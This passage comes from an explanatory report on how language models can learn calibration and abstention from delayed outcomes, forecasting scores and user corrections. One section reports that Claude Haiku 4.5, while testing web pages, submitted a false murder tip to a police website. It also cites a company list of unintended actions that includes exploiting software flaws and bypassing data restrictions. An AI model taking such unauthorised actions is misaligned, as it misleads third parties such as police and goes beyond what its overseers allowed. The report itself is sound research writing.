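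In the example, *p* is 5% and half of the reports take more than a week, so the likelihood of having no report by day seven is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Training fits *p* and λ to all the answers together, with and without reports. An answer from an hour ago with no report has almost no effect on *p*, while one from last year counts nearly as a true negative. In a full model, *p* and λ can both depend on the question, to allow for code errors surfacing faster than errors about history.

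Yasui and Fujita instead give each training example a weight. In the example, on day seven, a reported answer should count twice (5/2.5), since only half of the reports are in, and an unreported answer should count about 0.97 times (95/97.5). Their method outperformed an existing one on recorded data and in a live experiment. *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions* (2019) assumes no particular shape for the delay and also handles labels that are more likely to be missing for some examples than others. It did best against earlier methods when delays were severe or did not follow the shape those methods assumed.

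These methods recover the 5% of answers that eventually draw a report, but they miss the errors that nobody reports. Advertisers usually need to count only the purchases that eventually happen, because a purchase that never happens brings in no money. A chatbot's error still matters when nobody reports it, as it does for the student who presents the wrong meaning of PGGB. A developer who borrows the advertisers' methods therefore still needs the random checks.

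The harm from an error can also arrive late. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) addresses delayed feedback when predicting the value of what people buy after a click, rather than whether they buy. The equivalent for a chatbot would be estimating *b* in the threshold rule before all the harm has occurred.

### A false tip that nobody reported

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in the site's form as though it might have information about the case. It should have abstained by leaving the form unsubmitted.

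Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on September 28, 72 days after its model sent it, and alerted the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If Anthropic had been updating the model weekly on feedback from its actions, it would have released ten versions before anyone could have labelled the tip a mistake.

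Waiting for a complaint would have taken even longer, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. From the evidence available in August, an automatic system would have judged the task successful, since the form had accepted the submission and nobody had objected.

Anthropic found the case by reviewing its own records, which is equivalent to checking answers that no user has reported. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the cases the company has found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) adds that the other kinds included exploiting software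 flaws and bypassing restrictions on data.

The tip's low impact also makes it hard to learn from its consequences. A spam filter caught it, so a reward based on measured harm would have been close to zero, even though another police force's filter might let a similar tip through. Instead of relying on feedback, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, turned off internet access for internal tests, and said that it was changing the model's training.

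### Assigning blame for a failed task

When a tip turns out to be false, the mistaken action is easy to identify. But a failed build, a reverted commit (a code change that someone later undoes) or a reopened support case may follow dozens of actions, most of them reasonable. Working out which actions caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task, each step has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, and any wrong step makes the build fail. The build succeeds about 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰). When it fails, the chance that any particular step was wrong rises only from 3% to 4.3% (0.03/0.70), so the developer learns very little about each step despite knowing for certain that the task failed.

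The simplest policy gradient gives all 40 steps the same reward. A sound step therefore gets a lower reward when it shares a task with a bad one, but sound steps appear more often in successful tasks, so training should favour them over many tasks. This takes a great deal of data, and the agent is slow to learn where it should have stopped.

Developers can often find the step that caused a failure more easily in coding tasks, because they can rerun the code. If the task produced 40 commits and each version of the code builds on its own, a binary search finds the first failing version in at most six builds. For other tasks, the developer can restart the agent several times from a saved point. If eight of ten runs succeed when they start just before step 12, but only one of ten succeeds when they start just after it, step 12 probably caused the failure. Neither method works for a customer support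 case, because the developer cannot return the customer to their earlier situation.

Outcomes are also imperfect labels. A build can fail because a server was down or because of another programmer's change. A team may revert a sound commit after changing its plans. A support case may stay closed because the customer has moved to another supplier, so, as with unreported errors, the lack of a complaint doesn't show that the answer was right.

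Unlike a chatbot, an agent also has to base its decision to abstain on the probability that the whole task will succeed. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 and handing the task back earns 0, the agent should continue only while that probability is at least 50%. If each step has a 97% chance of success, the agent should hand the task back when more than 22 steps remain. An agent that considered only the next step would never hand the task back, because 97% is well above the threshold.

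A model can also read the record of a task and write down what went wrong. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training loop. The system extracts general lessons from records of the model's attempts on the user's side, then trains the model to behave the same way without the lessons in its prompt as it does with them. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

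Ye and colleagues found that the extracted lessons worked much better than the raw records. This is encouraging for credit assignment because a lesson can single out one step among 40. However, they tested the method on text-based games, which are far easier to score than software that somebody has to maintain. Accuracy and efficiency improved over successive rounds, but these measures do not show whether the model became better at stopping when it should.

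They also found it critical that the lessons came from the same model that was being trained. This makes late outcomes less useful for such a method. If the model is updated weekly, the version that wrote a commit has long been replaced by the time a team reverts the commit six weeks later, and the current version may make different mistakes.

### Reverts, retractions and corrections

Programmers can revert a patch after the model has already learned from it as a success. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches, 950 pass the build on the first day, and programmers revert 60 of those within 30 days. The success rate falls from 95% to 89%. If the agent is meant to abstain when the success rate is below 90%, it should hold back similar patches, but the first-day rate would lead it to submit them.

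The developer can wait a month before using any label, or use the early labels and correct them later. If the learner keeps counts, the developer can simply change 60 successes to failures and recalculate. Corrections are harder with a language model, which has no separate record of how each label changed its parameters. This is a practical reason to put the decision to abstain in a small separate selector model, as Terven and colleagues did. Retraining the selector on 8,000 corrected labels is much easier than retraining the model that writes the answers.

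Journals can also reverse a decision to publish, by retracting a paper they no longer consider reliable. For a smaller fault, they can publish a correction. The delay before a retraction varies widely. *The Lancet* took nearly twelve years, from 1998 to 2010, to retract Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In 2020 it retracted a study of hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 treatment 13 days after publication, because the authors could not vouch for the data.

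For most of those twelve years, a system that treated unretracted papers as sound would have learned the wrong label for the vaccine paper. The correction for unreported errors applies here too, but a much smaller share of errors is reported. Suppose 5% of papers contain a serious error and journals retract 0.2% of all papers, always for such errors. Each retraction then represents 25 flawed papers. If 10% of papers contain a serious error, each retraction represents 50, and it is impossible to tell from retraction records alone which figure is right.

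Retracted papers are also an unrepresentative sample, because outside readers examine famous and alarming claims much more closely than obscure ones. A model trained on retractions could become cautious about vaccines but remain confident about a little-read materials science paper whose results nobody has tried to replicate.

A retraction also applies to a whole paper, whereas a model answers questions about particular claims. Journals retract some papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the findings in those papers may still be true. Even a fraudulent paper usually contains accurate background information. A correction would often make a better training example because it identifies the faulty figure or sentence.

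A language model may repeat a retracted finding because its training data ended before the retraction. Training on later data may not fix this, because that data may still contain the paper, its citations and the news coverage, alongside one short retraction notice. For a paper that a journal has already retracted, looking up its status is more reliable than training. Crossref, which registers identifiers for papers, publishes a database of retractions that a system can search before it answers. The system can then take new retractions into account without any change to the model.

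A model can look up retracted papers in a database, so training on retractions would have to teach it when to doubt a paper that no journal has retracted yet. TruthRL, RLCR and ExAUL all learned from reference answers, so their results don't show whether this would work. A developer could test it by training a model only on retractions from before a certain date, then checking whether the model is less confident about papers retracted afterwards than about similar papers that still stand. The result would be provisional, because journals might later retract some of the papers in the comparison group. Forecasting questions don't have this problem, because the date on which someone will settle the answer is set in advance.

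## Training forecasts on events that have since resolved

Suppose a model gives a central bank a 60% chance of cutting interest rates by the end of June. On 1 July, anyone can check whether it did. The result is available even if the model declined to forecast, so feedback isn't limited to the questions it answered, and that one result is enough to score any probability the model could have stated. Most court rulings and inflation figures come out the same whatever a language model predicts, though a few forecasts do change the events they are about. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of whether models can learn calibration from delayed outcomes.

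### Scoring a stated probability

A single outcome can't show whether 60% was the right forecast, because a 60% chance allows either result. The developer needs a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score used in RLCR or the log score. Under the log score, a forecaster who states a probability *q* receives ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the average scores are

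- reporting 60%: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673
- reporting 90%: 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.984.

The 90% forecast scores better than the 60% forecast six times out of ten, −0.105 against −0.511. The other four times it scores −2.303 against −0.916, and these losses outweigh the gains. For any true chance *p*, the average score changes with the forecast *q* at the rate *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). This is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model gets its best average score by reporting its honest estimate of the chance.

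The Brier score is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is now 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². In the example, reporting 60% gives an average of 0.24 and reporting 90% gives 0.33. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the log score can fall without limit. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, which are useful minimum standards.

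Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. The tester sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If 45 of 60 events forecast at 90% happen, and 12 of 40 forecast at 30% do, the gaps are 15 points and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

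A forecaster can have a low calibration error without any skill. If 28% of events happen, a forecaster who says 28% every time has a calibration error of zero and a respectable Brier score of about 0.20. But these forecasts are useless for deciding which questions to answer.

### Future-as-Label

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on outcomes in this way. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due to resolve later. The model received only information from before the cutoff. The events also came after its own training data ended, so it could not have memorised the results.

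A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts. The usual language-model judge, by contrast, rereads the evidence the first model had and may share its mistakes. Gemini can still misread an article, but its errors don't depend on the forecast.

For each question, Qwen wrote four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. The training procedure calculated each forecast's log score and subtracted the average of the four scores. Suppose the event happens and the forecasts were 90%, 70%, 60% and 30%. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −1.20, which average −0.54. The 90% forecast scored 0.44 above average, so training makes Qwen more likely to produce the reasoning behind it. Reasoning like that behind the 30% forecast, which scored 0.66 below average, becomes less likely.

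On any one question, the training update favours the most extreme forecast on the side that turned out to be right, even if 60% was the best estimate from the available evidence. Only large penalties for confident wrong forecasts on other questions bring confidence back down, so this kind of training needs many questions.

Training also has to preserve the size of those losses. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation erased the size of the penalty for a wrong answer in the work of He and colleagues, and here the same step would teach overconfidence. Suppose the model samples two forecasts, 60% and 90%, for events with a true chance of 60%. After the division, whichever forecast scores better on an event gets +1 and the other gets −1. The 90% forecast scores better six times out of ten, so it averages +0.2 and the model learns to say 90%. Without the division, the 60% forecast averages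 +0.16 and the model learns to say 60%. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

The training set contained 5,120 generated questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions had later dates. Of these, 500 came from the same generator, and 293 were written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

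| Model | Metaculus: log score | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: log score | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 | −0.717 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 | −0.705 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.714 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
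| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 | −0.598 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model had a worse log score on both sets than always forecasting 50%. Training on outcomes cut its Brier score on Metaculus by 27% and its calibration error by about half, and it overtook a model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts had almost no effect, which suggests that the untrained model made mostly the same errors on each attempt. The gains on Metaculus are more persuasive because the model had never trained on questions from that source. But a calibration error of 10 points is still large for a product that is supposed to answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

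Turtel and colleagues used past events and had every question and outcome before training began, so training never had to wait for a result. They also discarded questions that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn calibration from outcomes, but not that a live feedback loop would work. In a live product, questions resolving over several weeks would have taken more than seven months to collect.

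*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a little evidence on whether the order of events matters in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and saw no notable difference between date order and random order. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, because the model that generated them had been given the article reporting it. Training on the questions without removing these hints made the model's forecasts worse. A live system doesn't have this problem, because the article reporting the answer hasn't been written when the question is asked.

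### Changing only the scoring rule

Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, so in theory the choice of rule shouldn't matter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this with five rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward, and tested each version on 965 others.

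The five rules differ in how they weight thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, as the RLCR reward does, while the log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%, and Beta(2,8) on low probabilities. The fifth rule, the spherical score, is another standard one.

The last column of the table shows how often an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

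| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The model trained on Beta(8,8), which might seem the ideal reward for a developer who wants a model to abstain below 50%, came last of the five even when the researchers scored them all by Beta(8,8). A likely reason is that the score hardly changes far from 50%, so the model got little training signal from most forecasts. It seems safer to train on a broad rule and apply the threshold afterwards, though the researchers ran each rule only once, with the same settings for all five.

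The small differences between the log and Brier rewards are less reliable. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds for each reward, the average ranking was identical and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score. The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), but the runs overlapped, with the worst log run at 0.063 and the best Brier run at 0.059.

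The ranking column matters most for a confidence cutoff like ExAUL's, and training barely changed it. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier score into three parts: less bias in the general level of the forecasts, less random noise, and more information about which events would happen. Bias accounted for about 60% of the improvement under both the log and the Brier reward. Information accounted for about 13% under the log reward and 37% under the Brier reward, and this difference was consistent across the seeds.

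Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. So they probably learned, in large part, that most of the things the news speculates about do not happen. That is useful, but it doesn't help a model judge which events are more likely than others.

### Weather forecasters and doctors

People have been doing something similar for much longer. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that US weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, reviewed research up to 1980 and also judged weather forecasters well calibrated, noting that they typically had several years of practice at stating probabilities.

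Doctors do much worse, and tend to overestimate the chance of disease. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians read descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease. Their median estimate for breast cancer before any test was 10%, but the evidence supported 0.2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that resident doctors, senior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States also tended to overestimate. Both studies used written cases, so they don't measure how accurate doctors' estimates are for their own patients.

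Feedback is an obvious explanation. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain and finds out the next day whether it rained. A doctor rarely writes down a probability, and may never learn what was wrong with a patient who went elsewhere or got better. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives this a theoretical basis. Forecasters who know every earlier outcome when they make each forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent, meaning that learning one result wouldn't change their forecast for the next. Doctors who suspect that they generally overestimate the chance of cancer don't meet that condition, because one mistake would be evidence of others.

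Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) asked 69 trainee general practitioners to diagnose 12 written cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 9. A randomly chosen half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. The cases were hard, and both groups got just over 40% right. Feedback made no significant difference to calibration.

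| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

The trainees who saw their mistakes became less confident, but mainly on the cases they got right. Their confidence was a poorer guide to which diagnoses to trust, which is the opposite of what abstention needs. (Kuhn and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is only suggestive.)

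An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that the same kind of feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that those participants learned they were usually right and raised their confidence overall. If so, the results on easy and hard cases are consistent, and resemble the bias correction in the forecasting models. A short run of outcomes shifts a person's general level of confidence, which helps when nearly every case warrants the same confidence but does little when cases differ. Twelve cases is also very few compared with years of daily weather forecasts or 5,120 training questions. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that trainees might learn more from feedback on how they reached the diagnosis, which could show them what their good and bad guesses have in common.

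### How good AI forecasters are now

Language models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

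These contests rank finished systems, so they can't show how much of the progress came from training on outcomes rather than from stronger models or better searching. They do show that language models can make useful estimates of how likely events are. The choice of bots matters a great deal, however, since a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

A model's stated probability may also be less reliable than an estimate based on its internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model was still overconfident after its developers had trained it on outcomes with reinforcement learning. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. The probes' predictions were substantially better calibrated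 than the model's stated confidence. The same approach worked on two general models without changing their weights. Developers can therefore use resolved events to train a small add-on, much as Terven and colleagues used graded answers to train a separate selector.

### From events to factual questions

Most questions to a chatbot are about things that have already happened or don't change, so training on forecasts is far more useful if the calibration carries over to those questions. Chandak and colleagues report that after training on news forecasts, their model was better calibrated when answering, without articles to consult, SimpleQA's short factual questions and two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

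This is the most direct evidence available, but a general drop in confidence could produce the same result. Small models get very few SimpleQA questions right, so lowering their confidence on every question would make them look better calibrated. To show that the model had learned something more specific, we would also need to see its confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than before.

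Other experiments on carry-over between subjects give mixed results. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward on trivia questions cut calibration error on trivia from 42.0% to 15.7%, but the same model's error on school mathematics was 33.3%, slightly worse than the 32.2% with no training. A reward based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, did carry over, with errors of 7.2% on trivia and 3.2% on mathematics. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics improved calibration on both science and trivia questions. *CalibraRL* (2026), which rewards abstention as well as confidence, found that results depended on which dataset the model was trained on and which it was then tested on.

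Calibration training also transfers unevenly in people. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained volunteers to state better probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer who trains a model on elections should therefore measure its calibration on questions about medicines before using it for them.

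### From a probability to "I don't know"

Calibration alone doesn't make a model abstain, and a proper scoring rule gives it no reason to.

Chandak and colleagues accidentally trained a model to abstain. Their questions were open-ended, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, so the model had to give a name as well as a probability. They first used the RLCR reward, which averages *p*² for a model that reports its true confidence, where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero earns 0. The model had almost nothing to gain from guessing, so it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

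Chandak and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because a model that never guesses on hard questions can't learn which guesses work. They added an extra point for a right answer, which raised the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses. Accuracy improved and the Brier score did not get worse. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still earned the highest average reward by reporting its actual confidence.

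(The log score would have been a bad choice for these questions. If a model earned 1 for a right answer plus its log score, an honest 50% guess would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues' proof that a model can learn to be both accurate and calibrated applies to bounded rules, which the log score is not.)

The model that guessed more during training was thus the better forecaster, with abstention left for later. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know", as a possible use of calibration that they had not tested. By the threshold rule, a 10% cutoff is right only if a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good, so most uses would need a higher cutoff.

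A fixed cutoff works only if the system applies it. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) let the models decide whether to give a forecast. He asked twelve frontier models questions that were close to coin flips, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of professional-looking market indicators, although the probabilities themselves barely changed.

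The models' answers were less reckless than the 54% suggests. Only 7.5% of responses with the panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, so a client would usually have seen a forecast close to 50%. But the panel made the models more likely to answer without changing the belief that should have determined whether they answered. In a separate comparison, a panel of figures Aggarwal had invented had almost the same effect as a real one. Models gave a probability 36.8% of the time with the invented panel, 37.6% with the real one and 24.5% with none.

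Aggarwal found two ways to make models abstain from unknowable questions without waiting for outcomes. The first was to ask the models to say whether a question was knowable before answering it. They called the question unknowable 90% of the time and answered only 0.4% of the questions they had called unknowable. The second was to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model stopped answering the original market questions altogether, and its abstention carried over to questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. The training worked only when the required format let the model reason before deciding. In one run of a variant whose format did not allow this, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions with a probability.

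## Learning from corrections in conversation logs

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no fixed date when the correct answer becomes known, and often the only evidence about an answer is the user's next message. If a model writes a function and the user replies that it crashes on an empty list, the reply shows that the function is wrong and roughly how to fix it.

To train a model on users' replies, the developer first classifies each message that follows an answer, usually by prompting another language model. The developer then converts the class into a reward, or has a model rewrite the answer to take account of the reply. Training then makes the rewarded or rewritten answer more likely.

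### Finding the feedback

A common scheme, from 2024 work by Shachar Don-Yehiya and two co-authors, has five kinds of feedback. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Reply to a function that averages a list | What the developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Write a function that averages any list, even an empty one" | Something was missing, perhaps from the request |
| Complaint | "That doesn't work" | The answer failed |
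| Correction | "It should return 0 for an empty list" | The answer failed, and what would have been right |
| Request for clarification | "Which version of Python is this for?" | The answer left something out |
| Approval | "Great, thanks" | The user is satisfied for now |

Many researchers take their logs from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages from WildChat. Of the messages after the opening request, 55% were new requests, 43% were further attempts at the same request and under 2% were praise. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. The 43% is probably higher than the 17% because Jin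 and colleagues counted messages that only added detail to a request as further attempts.

Automatic classifiers also make mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models seem to do better. When Peng and colleagues inspected 200 labels from gpt-oss-120b, most of the positive and negative ones were right.

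### From a reply to an update

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes ReSpect, an early system for learning from corrections in conversation, built around a picture game. A person and a model both see ten abstract shapes. Over up to 20 turns, the person describes three to five target shapes and the model tries to select them. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the 8-billion-parameter playing model labelled every move as good or bad based on what the person wrote next. The researchers then trained the playing model on the good moves.

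The share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the researchers brought back the first version at the end, it still won only 33%, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain.

Training on good moves alone worked better than also penalising bad ones. Chen and colleagues explain that rejecting a move doesn't show which of the many alternatives is right. But training only on approved answers is a problem for teaching abstention, because wrong answers go unpenalised. The model then always does better by guessing than by abstaining, as on most graded tests. Guessing did no harm in a game where the player wanted a move every turn.

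When users rarely give feedback, a developer can train a reward model to predict it, then use the predictions on every response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with a method they call RLUF. It uses the heart emoji that users can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They trained the reward model on a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, using the predicted chance of a heart as one reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

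WildReward, the reward model from Peng and colleagues, learns from written replies instead. They rated responses from 1 to 4, for explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, and discarded neutral cases. For a new response, the model estimates the chance that the rating *y* would exceed each of the lower levels, and the reward is the expected rating:

*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3).

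If those chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reward is 2.6.

Both methods reduce a user's reply to a number and lose what the user asked for. Jin and colleagues' method, RLHI, has a model rewrite the answer using the reply, and pairs the rewrite with the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. For requests with no useful reply, a second version of RLHI generates 64 responses and uses a reward model to pick the best and worst for that user.

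Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, dispense with the classifier, the reward model and the rewrite. Their method is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. It compares how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of one) before and after seeing the user's reply. The training signal for token *yᵢ* is

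*Aᵢ* = log [π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)],

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the reply and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that token. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, the model adds a sentence after "YES", and the user complains. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a 60% probability at first, and 6% with the complaint in view. The signal is ln(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, so training discourages the model from continuing. The word "YES" keeps about the same probability and is left almost unchanged.

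This helps assign credit within a single answer, since a complaint about one phrase need not count against the rest. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely shift and the model learns almost nothing.

| Method | Data | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSpect | 7,230 games, across all versions | Live games | Games won: 31% → 82% |
| RLUF | 1 million messages from Meta's chatbot | Live randomised trial | 28% more hearts |
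| RLHI, with rewrites | WildChat conversations from 1,268 users | OpenAI's o3 compares replies with ChatGPT's originals | Win rate: 32.5% → 54.9% |
| WildReward | 186,000 rated WildChat responses | Six benchmarks, after using the rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B | Average score: 58.1 → 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 14,000 selected WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0, on which a language model compares replies | Qwen3-8B's win rate: 49.3% → 51.9% |

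These results measure very different things. ReSpect's model started out as a poor player of one game, and its partner could always see the right answer. RLUF's 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, and the same chatbot's average helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%.

Improvements credited to users can also come from elsewhere. Jin and colleagues ran a control in which the model rewrote each answer without seeing the original or the user's reply. Training on those rewrites raised the win rate from 32.5% to 46.3%, while training on rewrites that used the reply raised it to 52.0%. Neither trained model received a user summary at test time. The replies therefore accounted for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval, the two kinds of rewrite were nearly tied, at 34.7% and 35.2%.

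Filtering mattered more. RLHI gained 23.4 points on the user-based test when a reward model discarded poor rewrites and requests, but only 2.5 points without it. Anyone using the method therefore needs a good independent judge of quality for the logs to be of much use.

RLHI's experiment on reasoning has a different limitation, which is that it used simulated users. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on conversations in which a simulated user pointed to a faulty step in a mathematics solution. The researchers chose these steps from a dataset in which people had already marked the errors. The experiment shows that accurate complaints are useful for training, but real users can't be relied on to provide them.

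### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps with training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from the logs, then trained two smaller models on sets of 20,000 of these answers. The table gives the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, on WildChat requests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-turn questions, while WildBench's requests are longer and more detailed.

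| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on short questions and the worst on detailed ones. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. They also called the feedback noisy. When a reward model compared the new answers on another set of logs, those written with the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the reward model could see the complaint.

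*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes the problem to the judges. The researchers gave models faulty answers to revise, with and without feedback, and a separate model checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. Some were good answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, for example by deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every user's account. The rest came from real conversations in which the user had complained.

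| Share of problems fixed | No feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled answers, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Spoiled answers, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

They then took the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. The judge tended to choose stylistic improvements and to miss errors that the revising model had also been unable to find on its own. The 48% that Liu and colleagues found could therefore reflect a poor judge more than poor feedback.

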